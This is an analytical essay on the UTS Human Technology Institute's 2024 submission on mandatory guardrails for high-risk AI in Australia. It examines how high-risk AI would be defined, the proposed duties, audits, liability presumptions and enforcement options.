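# The UTS Human Technology Institute's 2024 submission on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in Australia

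## The 2024 consultation and the institute's submission

In 2024 Australia had no statute specifically for artificial intelligence (AI). Consumer, privacy, copyright and anti-discrimination laws applied to AI much as they did to any other tool, which lawyers call a technology-neutral approach. That September the federal government proposed adding AI-specific duties and asked the public how it should do so. The Human Technology Institute (HTI), a centre at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) that works on the governance of new technology, replied on 4 October with ten recommendations. Its submission, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* by Farthing, Perry and colleagues (2024), is mostly advice on drafting: how to define the AI that the law would cover, what to require of the organisations behind it, and how to enforce those requirements.

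The Australian government consulted on AI in 2023, and in an interim response in January 2024 it concluded that voluntary commitments from companies would not prevent harm. It promised to consider mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk uses and to leave low-risk ones, such as planning parcel deliveries, largely alone. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources set out the details in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), usually called the Proposals Paper, which contained sixteen questions for the public.

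### Why the department thought existing law fell short

The department accepted that much existing law already applied to AI, and some regulators had begun to adapt their rules. Since March 2024, for instance, a mandatory code had required search engines to take steps to keep child sexual abuse material out of AI-enabled results. But the department was concerned that such protections applied only within each regulator's remit, and that thresholds and penalties differed between regimes.

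It also found gaps that ran across the regimes. Many statutes assume that a human makes the decision, so it can be unclear who is responsible when software makes it. People harmed by an AI system may be unable to prove a case because they can't see how the system worked. Many existing duties apply to deployers, the organisations that use AI to provide a product or service, but not to developers, who design and train it. Much of the law operates only after the damage is done, which poorly suits a technology that can repeat one error across a whole economy. The department wanted duties that apply before release, as they already do for medicines.

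The department's examples of harm support this argument less than they first appear to. Several of the best known happened abroad: a hiring program at Amazon that favoured men, the arrest of an African American man after a false facial match, and a British algorithm for grading exams. They show that AI can do harm, but not that Australian law would have been unable to deal with it, since discrimination law already covers some of these harms. The points about proof and timing are stronger, because a right to sue is of little use to a person who cannot find out what happened.

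### Which AI would count as high-risk

The department proposed two routes into the high-risk category. The first covers systems whose uses are known or foreseeable. An organisation would judge its own system by considering:

- harm to a person's human rights
- harm to a person's physical or mental health or safety
- adverse legal effects on a person, defamation, or effects of similar significance
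- harm to groups, or to the collective rights of cultural groups
- harm to the wider economy, society, environment or rule of law
- how severe and extensive any of those harms would be

Whether a system counted as high-risk would depend mostly on how it was used. A program that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would be high-risk, while one that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not. Some uses of facial recognition could be high-risk, but the department gave unlocking one's own phone as an example of a use that need not be. The European Union and Canada had instead drawn up lists of high-risk uses, and the department asked whether Australia should do the same.

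The second route is for general-purpose AI, meaning models with many possible uses, such as large language models. Nobody can foresee all of those uses, so the department proposed applying the guardrails to every such model, but asked whether a narrower test would be better.

### The ten guardrails

An organisation that develops or deploys high-risk AI would have to:

1. Set up and publish a process that settles who is accountable and how it will comply with the law.
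2. Run a process for finding and reducing risks.
3. Protect the system, and check the quality and origin of its data.
4. Test the system before release and monitor it afterwards.
5. Make sure that people can understand the system, oversee it and step in.
6. Tell people when AI informs a decision about them, when they are dealing with AI, and when AI has made the content they see.
7. Give people whom the system affects a way to challenge it.
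8. Share what other organisations in the supply chain need to know to manage risks.
9. Keep records that let outsiders check compliance.
10. Carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the guardrails, before release and periodically after that.

Some of the guardrails include demanding requirements that aren't clear from their short titles. The fourth would require developers of general-purpose models to run adversarial tests, which deliberately probe for dangerous capabilities. The ninth would require anyone training a large state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities to disclose the training run to the government.

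### Three ways to make them law

The department's first option was to amend existing laws one by one, so that each regulator would build the guardrails into its own regime. Businesses already know those regimes, and the government could learn as it went. But some regulators might give AI a low priority, and duties that apply before an AI system is released would be possible only where the underlying law already allowed them.

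The second option was framework legislation. Parliament would pass one statute containing the definitions, the threshold for high-risk AI and the guardrails, but these would bind nobody until other laws were amended to refer to them. Existing regulators would then enforce them with their existing penalties. Australia would have consistent AI terms across its laws, but no regulator's jurisdiction would expand, so developers at the top of the supply chain might still not be covered.

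The third option, an Australian AI Act, would be enforceable in its own right. An independent regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers, would oversee it. The Act could exempt sectors whose laws already served the same purpose, as in a bill then before the Canadian Parliament. The drawbacks would be the risk of duplicated duties and the time and money needed to equip the regulator.

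The department did not choose among the three options, but it was most critical of the first. It expected that option to make gaps and inconsistencies worse, and thought it might need parts of the other two to work.

### The voluntary standard

*Preparing for voluntary standards and mandatory legislation* (Bloch and Orban, 2024) reports that the government published the Proposals Paper on 5 September 2024, together with a set of guidelines that organisations could follow at once. These guidelines, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), also contain ten guardrails, and the first nine closely match the mandatory ones. The tenth voluntary guardrail is to engage with the people an organisation's systems affect, while the tenth mandatory guardrail is conformity assessment.

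The two documents also differ in scope. The standard covers all organisations and all AI, high-risk or not, though the first edition concentrates on deployers because most Australian businesses that use AI are deployers. The department said the standard was meant to show businesses what future legislation might look like.

HTI had helped to write the standard. The National AI Centre, the government body behind it, names the institute in the acknowledgements as one of three partners in its creation, with CSIRO's Data61 and the Gradient Institute, and thanks it. In its submission, HTI cites the standard with approval but does not mention that role. HTI also calls the missing duty to consult "the only significant difference" between the two lists, overlooking conformity assessment.

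### The institute and its authors

Edward Santow and Nicholas Davis founded HTI, and Ed Husic, then the minister for industry and science, launched it on 18 October 2022, as UTS (2022) reported. Santow was Australia's Human Rights Commissioner from 2016 to 2021 and led the Human Rights Commission's work on AI, according to a conference biography, *Professor Edward Santow*. The submission reflects that background. It relies on the Commission's 2021 report on human rights and technology and treats human rights law as the natural measure of risk.

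By 2024 the institute had already worked on AI policy. In 2022 Davis, Santow and their colleague Lauren Perry published a model law for facial recognition. HTI had also studied how Australian workers experienced the introduction of AI, and the department cited that study in the Proposals Paper.

Sophie Farthing, Lauren Perry, Sarah Sacher and Santow wrote the 2024 submission. Davis was not a co-author, although he was co-director of the institute and co-wrote its 2023 and 2025 submissions. In an article published under his own name while the consultation was open, he welcomed both documents as a good start. He argued mainly from economics that buyers of AI know far less than sellers about what a product does, and that bad products can thrive in such a market.

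Santow was also connected to the proposals through the temporary AI Expert Group, whose job was to advise the Department of Industry, Science and Resources on guardrails for high-risk AI. Husic appointed him to the group early in 2024, as UTS announced in *Ed Santow appointed to AI Expert Group*. The Gradient Institute, whose chief executive was also a member, reported in *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard* that the department had developed the Proposals Paper in consultation with the group. The department had expected the group to finish on 30 June 2024, but the submission, dated October, still lists Santow as a member.

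HTI disclosed the seat at the front of the submission, and there is nothing improper in it. But one of the four authors had advised on the policy that the institute was now assessing, so agreement between HTI and the department counts for somewhat less than it would if the two were unconnected. They disagreed about defence and national security. The department proposed to treat these separately, as other countries had done, and HTI opposed any broad exemption for them.

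### A conditional position

In the submission, Farthing and colleagues declined to say whether the government had struck the right balance between technology-neutral and AI-specific reform. They assumed that it meant to legislate along the lines of the Proposals Paper, and advised on how to do it well. They thought technology-neutral law should be the main response to AI, because it adapts better as technology changes, and that AI-specific laws have a secondary role.

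The institute described the need to address harm from high-risk AI as "immediate". It argued that reforms to privacy, copyright, consumer and administrative law, which were under way or under consideration, would not be enough alone, and that a piecemeal approach was unlikely to produce a coherent response. In the meantime, harms would probably spread and businesses would remain uncertain.

HTI's positions are just about consistent. Someone can think that general law should do most of the regulating and still want one statute to connect its parts. But predicting that harms will spread for lack of "overarching safeguards" takes a side on whether such a statute is needed. The neutrality is best read narrowly, as a refusal to say how the government should divide its effort between the two kinds of law. Six days later the institute was less reserved even about that, writing of the path to AI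 reform that "it must be taken" in its summary of the submission, published by UTS (2024).

HTI cited the conduct of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, as evidence of urgency. *Facebook admits to scraping every Australian adult user's public photos and posts* (Evans, 2024) reported on testimony that Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's global privacy director, gave to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in September 2024. Under questioning, Claybaugh agreed that Meta had trained its AI on Australian adults' public posts going back to 2007, unless users had set them to private. Users in the European Union could opt out of this use of their data but Australians could not, a difference Claybaugh attributed to European laws.

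HTI argued that Australians used to benefit from the "Brussels effect", the tendency of global companies to change their practices everywhere to comply with European law. It said that companies were now giving people only the protection that local law required.

The example supports that lesson well but is a weaker argument for the guardrails. Europeans got their opt-out through privacy law, which is technology-neutral. David Shoebridge, the Greens senator who had pressed Claybaugh on the point, blamed the government's failure to act on privacy. It is also unclear whether the ten guardrails would have given Australians an opt-out. The third would require developers to obtain their data legally and disclose its sources, but HTI's complaint was that no Australian law obliged Meta to offer an opt-out. If anything, the case supports the institute's other position, that general law should come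 first.

The submission follows the order of the government's questions. Part A (Recommendations 1 to 4) covers the definition of high-risk AI, including who should check an organisation's assessment of its own system and when a minister should be able to ban a technology. Part B (Recommendations 5 to 8) covers the guardrails one at a time, along with proposed additions and help for small businesses. Part C (Recommendations 9 and 10) covers which of the three legislative options to choose, who should be liable when AI causes harm, and how regulators and courts should enforce the new duties.

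## Which AI systems would be covered and what duties would apply

The ten guardrails would bind only the developers and deployers of high-risk AI, so an organisation's duties would depend first on how the law defined that term. HTI recommended that the statute set out a "matrix" of eight factors for organisations to weigh together. Six are the department's own principles with some changes. HTI added financial loss and property damage to the harms a person might suffer, and damage to liberal democracy to the harms to society. It also wanted organisations to consider the likelihood of each effect, as well as its severity and extent. The two new factors are the likely benefits to the public and the setting, because some settings, such as law enforcement and employment, are generally high-risk.

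Harm has no settled meaning in AI regulation, so HTI also proposed giving it a firmer legal basis by relying on the rights in the Human Rights (Parliamentary Scrutiny) Act 2011. Australia has no general federal human rights statute, but this Act refers to seven international treaties, and courts have spent decades interpreting the rights in them. Human rights law also settles conflicts between interests through a proportionality test, under which a limit on a right must serve a legitimate purpose, be likely to achieve it and go no further than necessary. Some rights, such as freedom from torture, cannot be limited.

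The rights are well defined, but the companies applying them would be new to doing so. A government normally has to defend a limit on rights in public, before a parliament or a court. Under HTI's scheme, a company would apply the same test to its own product and would have a commercial interest in the result.

HTI suggested borrowing a definition of "AI" from another major jurisdiction, such as the European Union. The EU's AI Act covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, decisions or other outputs. The Australian Information Industry Association, in its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024), objected that this wording would cover even a spreadsheet's auto-sum function. That seems exaggerated, since a sum follows a fixed rule and involves no inference. The Reserve Bank of Australia's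 *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* raises the more realistic concern that loose definitions would cover statistical models the bank has long used as one input among many.

### The hospital and the supermarket

HTI preferred its matrix to a fixed list of high-risk uses, and made the case with two imaginary tools. One manages stationery for hospital staff and has no bearing on patients. The other matches supermarket customers' faces to their social media profiles, without permission, to build a database of their shopping habits. HTI gave only its conclusions, but the eight factors would come out roughly like this:

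| Factor | Hospital stationery tool | Supermarket face-matching tool |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Healthcare, which suggests high risk | Retail, which does not |
| Human rights | No effect | Serious intrusion on privacy |
| Health, safety, money, property | No likely harm | No likely direct harm |
| Legal or similar effect | None | None, unless the shop acts on the data |
| Groups | No effect | Possible, if errors fall more on some groups |
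| Society | No effect | More surveillance of the public |
| Public benefit | Small savings | Little, as the shop gains most |
| Severity, extent, likelihood | Negligible | Near certain, and affects every shopper |

HTI rated the first tool low-risk and the second, the supermarket tool, probably high-risk. Both ratings are sensible, but the supermarket tool's rating rests mainly on privacy and the number of people affected, while the other factors are neutral or suggest lower risk. Because HTI gave no weights for the factors and no cut-off for high risk, a supermarket could fill in the same matrix in good faith and conclude that its tool is not high-risk.

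The examples also slightly understate how well a list could work. They show the problem with listing whole sectors, which would cover the stationery tool but miss the face-matching one. But the EU and Canadian lists, as the department summarised them in its Proposals Paper, consist mostly of uses. They include systems that identify or categorise people biometrically, which would probably cover the supermarket's face-matching tool. Their health entries concern matters such as access to care and medical devices, so they probably wouldn't cover the stationery tool. The EU also exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task.

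HTI argues more convincingly that a list provides no way to weigh one consideration against another. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, agreed in *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024) that principles were the better starting point, because a list can give "false certainty" if it is incomplete or out of date. The think tank Per Capita still wanted a list, as it explained in its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024). The two positions are closer than they look, because HTI would include a list of risky settings in its matrix and add government administrative decisions to that list.

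### How much certainty the matrix would give

The corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), liked the flexibility of principles but doubted that anyone could apply them consistently. In *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), it pointed out that without objective thresholds it is hard to say when a risk becomes high, for example when an AI system contributes one significant part of a decision on a loan or an insurance claim. The Australian Information Industry Association asked whether a system had to meet one of the department's principles or all of them. Under HTI's matrix, an organisation would weigh the factors together, which resolves the association's question but leaves open when a risk becomes high.

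The association proposed counting a system as high-risk only if it posed a clear and imminent threat of harm. That test would be more certain, but it would exclude much of what worried the department, such as a CV scanner that marks down women, which poses no imminent threat.

HTI's matrix could leave harmful systems outside the guardrails because HTI wanted organisations to take account of anything that already reduces the risk, including human oversight. The department's principles allowed for much the same. This is circular, because a lender that has staff check every AI credit score might conclude that its system is not high-risk, so the guardrail requiring human oversight would not apply. If the lender later dropped the checks, the law would depend on it to notice that its rating had changed. Rating each system as if it had no safeguards would avoid the problem.

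The other feature is public benefit, which would count towards a lower rating in HTI's matrix. The department's paper mentioned an AI-driven pulse oximeter that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, who then received too little treatment. Such a device can help many patients, which is a good reason to allow it, but the guardrails don't ban anything. They require testing and monitoring, which is how a manufacturer would find the error, so a large benefit shouldn't excuse the manufacturer from them.

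The Productivity Commission had a better way to account for benefits, which was to compare an AI system with whatever people would otherwise use. The standard for a self-driving car would then be a competent human driver rather than zero road deaths. Even so, this comparison could miss harm to a minority if the system was better on average.

To reduce uncertainty, HTI proposed that the government publish authoritative guidance and that organisations be able to ask a regulator or other independent authority to review their assessments of their own systems (Recommendation 2). A review would help a cautious company check its assessment. It would do little about careless companies that rate their systems too low, because only developers and deployers could request a review, and these companies have the least reason to do so. HTI suggested that review might be compulsory in some settings, such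 as weapons, but did not include this in the recommendation.

### Defence, prohibited technology and general-purpose AI

HTI proposed individual exceptions for defence and national security instead of a general exemption. An agency would have to argue that a particular requirement, such as a transparency rule, would compromise a lawful operation. An independent body would decide, much as a judge decides whether to issue a warrant. If it granted an exception, another form of oversight would generally replace the requirement.

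HTI cited the federal Work Health and Safety Act 2011 as a precedent. The Act allows the Chief of the Defence Force to declare that certain provisions do not apply to certain activities. For example, forces on operations overseas do not have to report deaths and injuries immediately. This shows that a safety law can cover the military with narrow exceptions, but it doesn't support the independent decision-maker, because the Chief of the Defence Force needs only a minister's approval.

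HTI was more willing to rely on a minister for prohibitions than for exemptions. Recommendation 4 would let the minister designate a technology as high-risk or prohibited, by legislative instrument, if it restricted human rights without justification. HTI's example was facial recognition that claims to detect people's emotions or sexual orientation, when an organisation uses it for decisions with serious consequences. *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, a submission by Angus, Bailo, Bello y Villarino and colleagues (2024), supported similar flexibility, calling for binding instruments to keep every part of the scheme up to date, including the high-risk category. However, HTI did not ask for an independent assessment before a ban, although it had insisted on one before an exemption.

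The submission said almost nothing about general-purpose AI. HTI said it did "not yet have a concluded view" on the department's proposal to cover every such model. ASIC, by contrast, supported the proposal, for the same reasons as the department. The Productivity Commission preferred to wait for real harms to emerge, and thought that rules based on hypothetical harms would be either ineffective or too restrictive. The Australian Information Industry Association gave customer service chatbots and small language models as examples of general-purpose AI that posed little risk.

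HTI was honest about being undecided, but this leaves a large gap. Because the matrix begins with the setting, it is little help with a model that has no particular setting. A bank could use it to work out whether its chatbot was high-risk, but the company that built the underlying model could not use it to work out whether it had any duties.

### Changes to the guardrails

Some submitters doubted that one set of duties could suit everyone. In *Mandatory Guardrails*, an advocacy group that supported binding rules for the most advanced systems argued that applying the same guardrails to all models, developers and deployers would probably overregulate, underregulate or do both. Ben Brooks also argued for obligations tailored to specific AI systems, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024).

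HTI kept the single list of guardrails but proposed dividing the duties more clearly between developers and deployers, and requiring more where the risks were higher. This partly answers the objection to a single list, but HTI didn't say whether the developer of a frontier model and the developer of a CV scanner should have the same duties.

HTI wanted the third guardrail to state that deployers must make reasonable efforts to check that a developer obtained its data lawfully. Developers would have to give them enough information to do so. The proposal drew on two 2021 rulings by Australia's Information Commissioner. One found that Clearview AI had broken privacy law by collecting people's facial images from the web without consent to train its facial recognition tool. The other found that the Australian Federal Police, which had used the tool, was responsible for its own compliance with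 privacy law.

The Australian Information Industry Association replied that disclosing training data would expose trade secrets, and that testing a model's outputs was a better guide to its performance. HTI's proposal partly addresses the first objection, because developers could give the information to deployers without publishing it. The second objection does not address the rule's purpose, because the police could have used output tests to learn how well Clearview's tool matched faces, but not where the face images came from.

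Developers would test a system for the settings they designed it for, and issue performance guarantees with terms of use. Deployers could rely on those guarantees unless they significantly altered the system or used it for another purpose. This would spare thousands of small deployers from repeating the same tests, but it could miss local problems. The department noted that a bowel-screening product might perform differently where patients have different diets. A hospital could therefore follow the terms of use and still have a tool that nobody had tested on patients like its own.

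The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources* that a general duty to test leaves unclear what to test for, which might be discrimination in criminal justice and reliability in critical infrastructure. HTI asked for clear guidance on compliance but did not say what tests in each sector should measure.

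HTI called **human oversight** one of the most important guardrails. It cited evidence that people who lack the relevant subject knowledge or technical skill are worse at correcting an AI system's errors. Yet it proposed requiring expertise or training in responsible AI principles, even though someone checking an AI diagnosis needs medical knowledge at least as much.

The Center for Data Innovation thought a focus on AI could distract from bad administration. It cited Robodebt, an automated scheme that began in 2016 and sent Australians more than 700,000 welfare debt notices, of which 470,000 were wrong. The method was unlawful, and the scheme lacked proper legal review and supervision. Better oversight and appeals might have helped, but a definition of AI that requires inference might not have covered Robodebt, which averaged income data. The case is consistent with HTI's view that technology-neutral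 law should come first.

HTI wanted developers and deployers to be able to explain decisions made using AI that had a legal or similarly significant effect. Deployers would also have to tell people how to get a human to review these decisions. HTI valued transparency mostly as a means to accountability, which fits well with ASIC's warning that consumers often ignore or misunderstand disclosures. A notice that AI was involved is more useful if people can then challenge the decision.

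### Outside audits and the New York example

HTI wanted outside auditors to assess most high-risk systems under the tenth guardrail, and a regulator to assess the most dangerous, instead of letting organisations certify themselves. But it conceded that AI auditing was not yet mature in Australia. The Australian Information Industry Association agreed, but concluded that companies with adequate internal processes should be free to use them. It is also unclear whether auditors and regulators could handle the number of systems. ASIC had recently reviewed 23 financial firms and found more than 600 AI and advanced analytics models in use or in development.

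HTI used New York City's experience to argue that legislators should not require audits without making clear how they would work. The city's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. HTI cited reports that companies were sidestepping the law or not publishing poor results.

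The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes that companies essentially decide for themselves whether theirs do. Jacob Metcalf, who co-wrote a study of the law, said that this gave employers "almost unlimited discretion", as reported in NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the audits measure only unequal outcomes by race and gender.

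In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the first two years of New York City's AI hiring law and called the city's enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The city has agreed to most of the recommended changes. Connecticut has since passed a law on similar tools that requires notices instead of audits from October 2027 (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026).

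New York's auditors were already independent, so the case casts some doubt on HTI's remedy. The law's bigger weaknesses were that employers could decide it didn't cover them and that officials rarely caught mistakes. An Australian law could fail in the same way if organisations rated the risk of their own systems and nobody checked the ones they called low-risk.

### Retirement plans, consultation and small firms

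Farthing and colleagues asked the government to consider two additional guardrails. One would require a plan for retiring a high-risk system safely. The plan would cover deleting personal data (including backups), keeping necessary records, protecting other systems that depend on the AI, and notifying users. People who had paid for a service, such as a health-monitoring app, might be due compensation or a replacement.

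HTI was undecided on whether the plan should include a "kill switch", an emergency means of shutting down a system that behaves dangerously. Husic, the minister, had raised the idea in September 2024. HTI saw some merit in a last line of defence, but objected that including one means assuming people have already let a system become so dangerous that nothing else will work. It thought testing and oversight from the start were probably better. This is a weak argument against having both, since factories have emergency stop buttons as well as safety inspections.

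The other new guardrail would require consultation with the people a system affects. HTI firmly believed this should apply to government, which must act in the public interest and provides services that vulnerable people depend on. For companies, it saw only "value in considering" such a duty, perhaps as part of the existing guardrails on risk management and testing. It acknowledged that proper consultation is slow and expensive, especially for small firms, and that some organisations consult only for show. But Australian employers already have to consult staff about major workplace changes.

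HTI relied on the same guardrail to protect First Nations peoples (Recommendation 7). It was concerned about biased systems, and about developers who scrape Indigenous art, stories and personal information from the internet to train generative AI without permission. Consultation could help a government agency avoid biased systems, but the scraping is mostly done by private companies building general-purpose models. HTI had only tentatively proposed a duty to consult for private companies, and had no settled view on general-purpose models.

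HTI recommended that a properly funded regulator or industry body give small and medium-sized businesses practical guidance (Recommendation 8). It did not propose to exempt them, and noted that the existing exemption in privacy law leaves millions of Australians without many protections. It also expected the burden to be modest, because most everyday uses of AI by small firms, such as data entry and marketing, would not be high-risk. Guidance would not pay for an outside audit, however. The Australian Information Industry Association wanted more support: money or tax relief for testing, duties that grow with the company, and regulatory sandboxes where firms could try out AI before complying in full.

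## Liability, enforcement and the proposal for an AI Commissioner

In Recommendations 9 and 10, Farthing and colleagues addressed what should happen when an organisation ignores the guardrails and harms someone. They illustrated part of their answer with an imaginary bank that has agreed to lend to a small business, Company X, if it passes a credit assessment. The bank makes the assessment with an AI tool that nobody has tested in the way the fourth guardrail requires. The tool is highly accurate for companies with a turnover above $10 million but often wrong about small ones, and more often wrong than other tools available to the bank. The bank, unaware of this, turns down Company X, which loses a lot of money and sues.

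HTI used the example only to explain how the guardrails might support a court claim, but the example is also a useful test of the whole scheme.

### Reasonable steps

HTI recommended requiring developers and deployers to take "reasonable steps" to comply with the guardrails, a lower standard than strict compliance. It compared this with the Work Health and Safety Act 2011, under which employers must do what is "reasonably practicable" to keep people safe. That test is objective, so an employer cannot escape liability by saying it thought it was doing enough. The employer must work out what it could do, then do it unless doing less would be reasonable in all the circumstances.

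The bank would be judged against a careful lender, which would probably have tested the tool on small businesses before using it on one, especially with better tools available. But HTI also wanted deployers to be able to rely on a developer's performance guarantees. If the developer had guaranteed the tool for small-business lending and the bank had followed the terms of use, the bank might well have taken reasonable steps, and the breach would be the developer's.

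The comparison with safety law makes HTI's wording look slightly stronger than it is. Safety law starts from everything an employer could do, while "reasonable steps" does not by itself set a starting point. Employers also need some leeway because nobody can guarantee a workplace without accidents. The same is true of testing a credit tool, but some of the guardrails require much simpler things, such as keeping records of those tests. A bank can certainly do that, and it is hard to see why the law should only require it to take reasonable steps.

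HTI also wanted the statute to state a clear objective, which could help a court decide what was reasonable. The objective it proposed was to protect people from harm and support innovation for economic benefit and society's wellbeing. These aims can conflict, and HTI did not say which should come first.

### Who would be liable

A company harmed by an AI product might not know whom to sue, because several companies can contribute to one product. HTI noted that it was unclear how the defences in consumer law would apply when the parts depend on each other and a defect may appear only after the sale. It therefore recommended a rebuttable presumption that whoever is responsible for making a decision using AI is liable for the effects of that decision, unless that party proves otherwise. HTI intended this for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, and the liable party would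 normally be the deployer.

Under the presumption, Company X would only have to show that the bank was responsible for the decision. The bank would then have to prove that the developer was at fault. This is sensible because the bank chose the tool and can demand information from its supplier. Without the presumption, the bank could blame the developer, and Company X would have to work out which of them was at fault without access to either business's internal information.

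The presumption only determines who would be liable, so Company X would still have to prove that the bank had treated it unlawfully and that it had lost money as a result. It is also unclear whether the presumption would help someone harmed by an AI system that makes no decision about them, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice.

The idea for the presumption came from the Australian Human Rights Commission. Farthing, Howell and colleagues (2021) recommended it in the Commission's *Human Rights and Technology Final Report*, while Santow was commissioner. They accepted that existing law would probably resolve most questions about liability for AI, and wanted the presumption for the ambiguous cases. Victoria Legal Aid was among those in favour. Microsoft and the Commonwealth Bank thought that existing law, such as negligence, made new legislation unnecessary.

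As HTI describes it, the presumption protects the injured person less than it did in the 2021 report. In that report, a decision-maker that relied on a third party would ordinarily stay liable for the third party's error, and could then try to recover the money from that party. In HTI's account, liability would pass to the developer once the bank showed that the developer was responsible. Company X might then have to pursue an overseas software company, a second dispute it would avoid if the bank stayed liable and pursued the developer itself.

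HTI cited the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive to show that such presumptions were not entirely new, but the European presumption had a different purpose. A claimant would have had to prove that the defendant was at fault, that the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI system's output, and that the output had caused damage. The court would then have presumed that the fault caused the output. That would have helped Company X connect the missing tests to its refusal, which HTI's presumption would not do. The directive never became law. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

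### Four ways to enforce the guardrails

HTI compared four routes, which Parliament could combine:

| Route | Who would act | What could follow | HTI's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | One or more regulators, or an industry ombudsman, after a complaint or on their own initiative | Orders to fix the problem and civil penalties | In favour |
| New right to sue | A person with a special interest in the breach | Damages or another remedy | Doubtful |
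| Piggy-back provision | A person who already has a legal claim | Whatever remedy that claim allows | In favour |
| Criminal offence | Prosecutors | Criminal liability for company officers | Too harsh, except for very serious defiance of a court or regulator |

HTI had reservations about a new right to sue because the guardrails are mostly duties to follow a process. An organisation can skip a step without harming anyone, or follow every step and still cause harm. If a breach alone were grounds to sue, people could bring claims without having suffered any loss a court could compensate.

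This is a good reason to draft the right narrowly rather than reject it. Parliament could limit it to people who prove that a breach harmed them. HTI's description already comes close to this, since HTI expected a court to provide a remedy for harm "proven from the non-compliance".

HTI preferred a piggy-back provision, which would let people use a breach of the guardrails to support a claim they already had. Company X has such a claim, because the bank owed it a duty to use "the care and skill of a prudent banker" in choosing and applying its credit assessment methods. Under the provision, the company could argue that using the tool without testing it on small businesses helped show that the bank had broken that duty.

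It could probably argue this anyway. A lender's failure to test its credit tool is plainly relevant to whether it acted prudently, and a court wouldn't need a special provision to recognise that. The guardrails would give the court a useful official standard for testing, but they would do so without the provision.

The example also depends on Company X already having a claim. If an untested program rejects a jobseeker's CV more or less at random, the jobseeker may have no contract with the employer and no case under discrimination law. The piggy-back provision would not help that person, however badly the employer had breached the guardrails.

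HTI did not explain how Company X found out about the tool's errors either. The ninth guardrail, on record-keeping, might help, but a bank that had broken one guardrail might have broken that one too. The 2021 report had a better answer, recommending that companies be required to obey a court's order to produce information even if their technology made that difficult, and that the court be able to draw an adverse inference if a company did not comply. HTI did not include this rule in Recommendations 9 and 10.

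### The Victorian experience

HTI based its provision on section 39(1) of Victoria's Charter of Human Rights and Responsibilities Act 2006. The Charter requires public authorities to respect 20 human rights. Under section 39(1), a person who can already seek a remedy because an authority acted unlawfully for some other reason may also seek that remedy on the ground that the authority breached the Charter. For example, someone asking the Supreme Court to review a government decision can add the Charter as a further ground (*Rights without remedies*, 2017).

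The Victorian Charter is more generous to claimants than the approach in HTI's bank example. Once a person has a suitable case, a breach of the Charter can justify a remedy in its own right, as HTI acknowledged by quoting a 2014 judgment, *Goode v Common Equity Housing*. In the bank example, a breach of the guardrails is only evidence for a different claim. If a court found that the bank had been prudent despite the missing tests, Company X would lose, though it might still win under the Victorian approach. HTI recommended a provision "based on" section 39(1) without saying which approach it meant. The Victorian wording would also need changes to work against companies, because it refers to the unlawful acts of public authorities and Company X's complaint is about a private bank's duty to its customer.

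Victoria chose this form because its government had said it did not intend to create a new right to sue. HTI acknowledged in a note that critics had found the result ambiguous and limited, but its main argument did not discuss the criticism. It should have, because an official reviewer had agreed with much of what the critics said. Young (2015) reviewed the Charter's first eight years in *From Commitment to Culture*, after more than 60 meetings and 109 written submissions. He proposed a remedies provision modelled on the law of the Australian Capital Territory (ACT), where people can sue over a breach of their rights without needing another legal claim. A state tribunal would have decided whether a breach had occurred, according to the Victorian Equal Opportunity and Human Rights Commission's *Reviews of the Charter*.

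Victoria has not substantially amended the Charter since it took effect in 2007. The Victorian Equal Opportunity and Human Rights Commission's *Charter reform discussion paper* (2026) repeats the call for a direct right to sue. The commission argues that needing a separate claim makes cases much more complex and leaves some breaches unchallenged. It adds that the risk of paying the other side's legal costs deters people, and that the defendant may control the relevant information and key witnesses. Company X would face both problems in a claim against a bank.

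The commission has an interest in reform, since it also wants the power to handle human rights complaints itself. But it has some evidence that a direct right to sue need not overwhelm the courts. When the ACT introduced one in 2009, the number of cases mentioning its human rights law rose at first, then quickly fell back to just above the earlier level. This is only a rough guide to what would happen with AI, because the ACT is small and its law mainly covers public authorities, while the guardrails would also cover large companies.

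HTI's proposal would avoid one weakness of the Victorian Charter, which does not entitle people to damages. Company X could claim damages for the bank's breach of duty. People would still need a separate claim, as they do under the Charter, and HTI offered no solution to this. A right to sue limited to people harmed by a breach would help the rejected jobseeker as well as Company X, and would still address HTI's objection to claims without loss.

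### Rewards for compliance

In Recommendation 10, HTI asked the government to consider incentives as well as enforcement. It suggested practical guidance, a preference for compliant companies in government contracts, and lower legal liability for organisations that had demonstrated compliance.

Giving compliant suppliers preference in government contracts would do little harm, but might not achieve much. Once the guardrails were mandatory, every supplier of high-risk AI would have to comply with them, so the government would be rewarding companies for obeying the law. Asking suppliers for independent proof of compliance would be more useful.

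The reduction in liability is harder to defend. Suppose the bank had tested its tool properly but carelessly ignored accounts showing that the tool was wrong about Company X. The presumption would make the bank liable by default, and the company would have a good claim. Recommendation 10 could then reduce the amount the company recovered because of the bank's tests, even though those tests had not helped the company.

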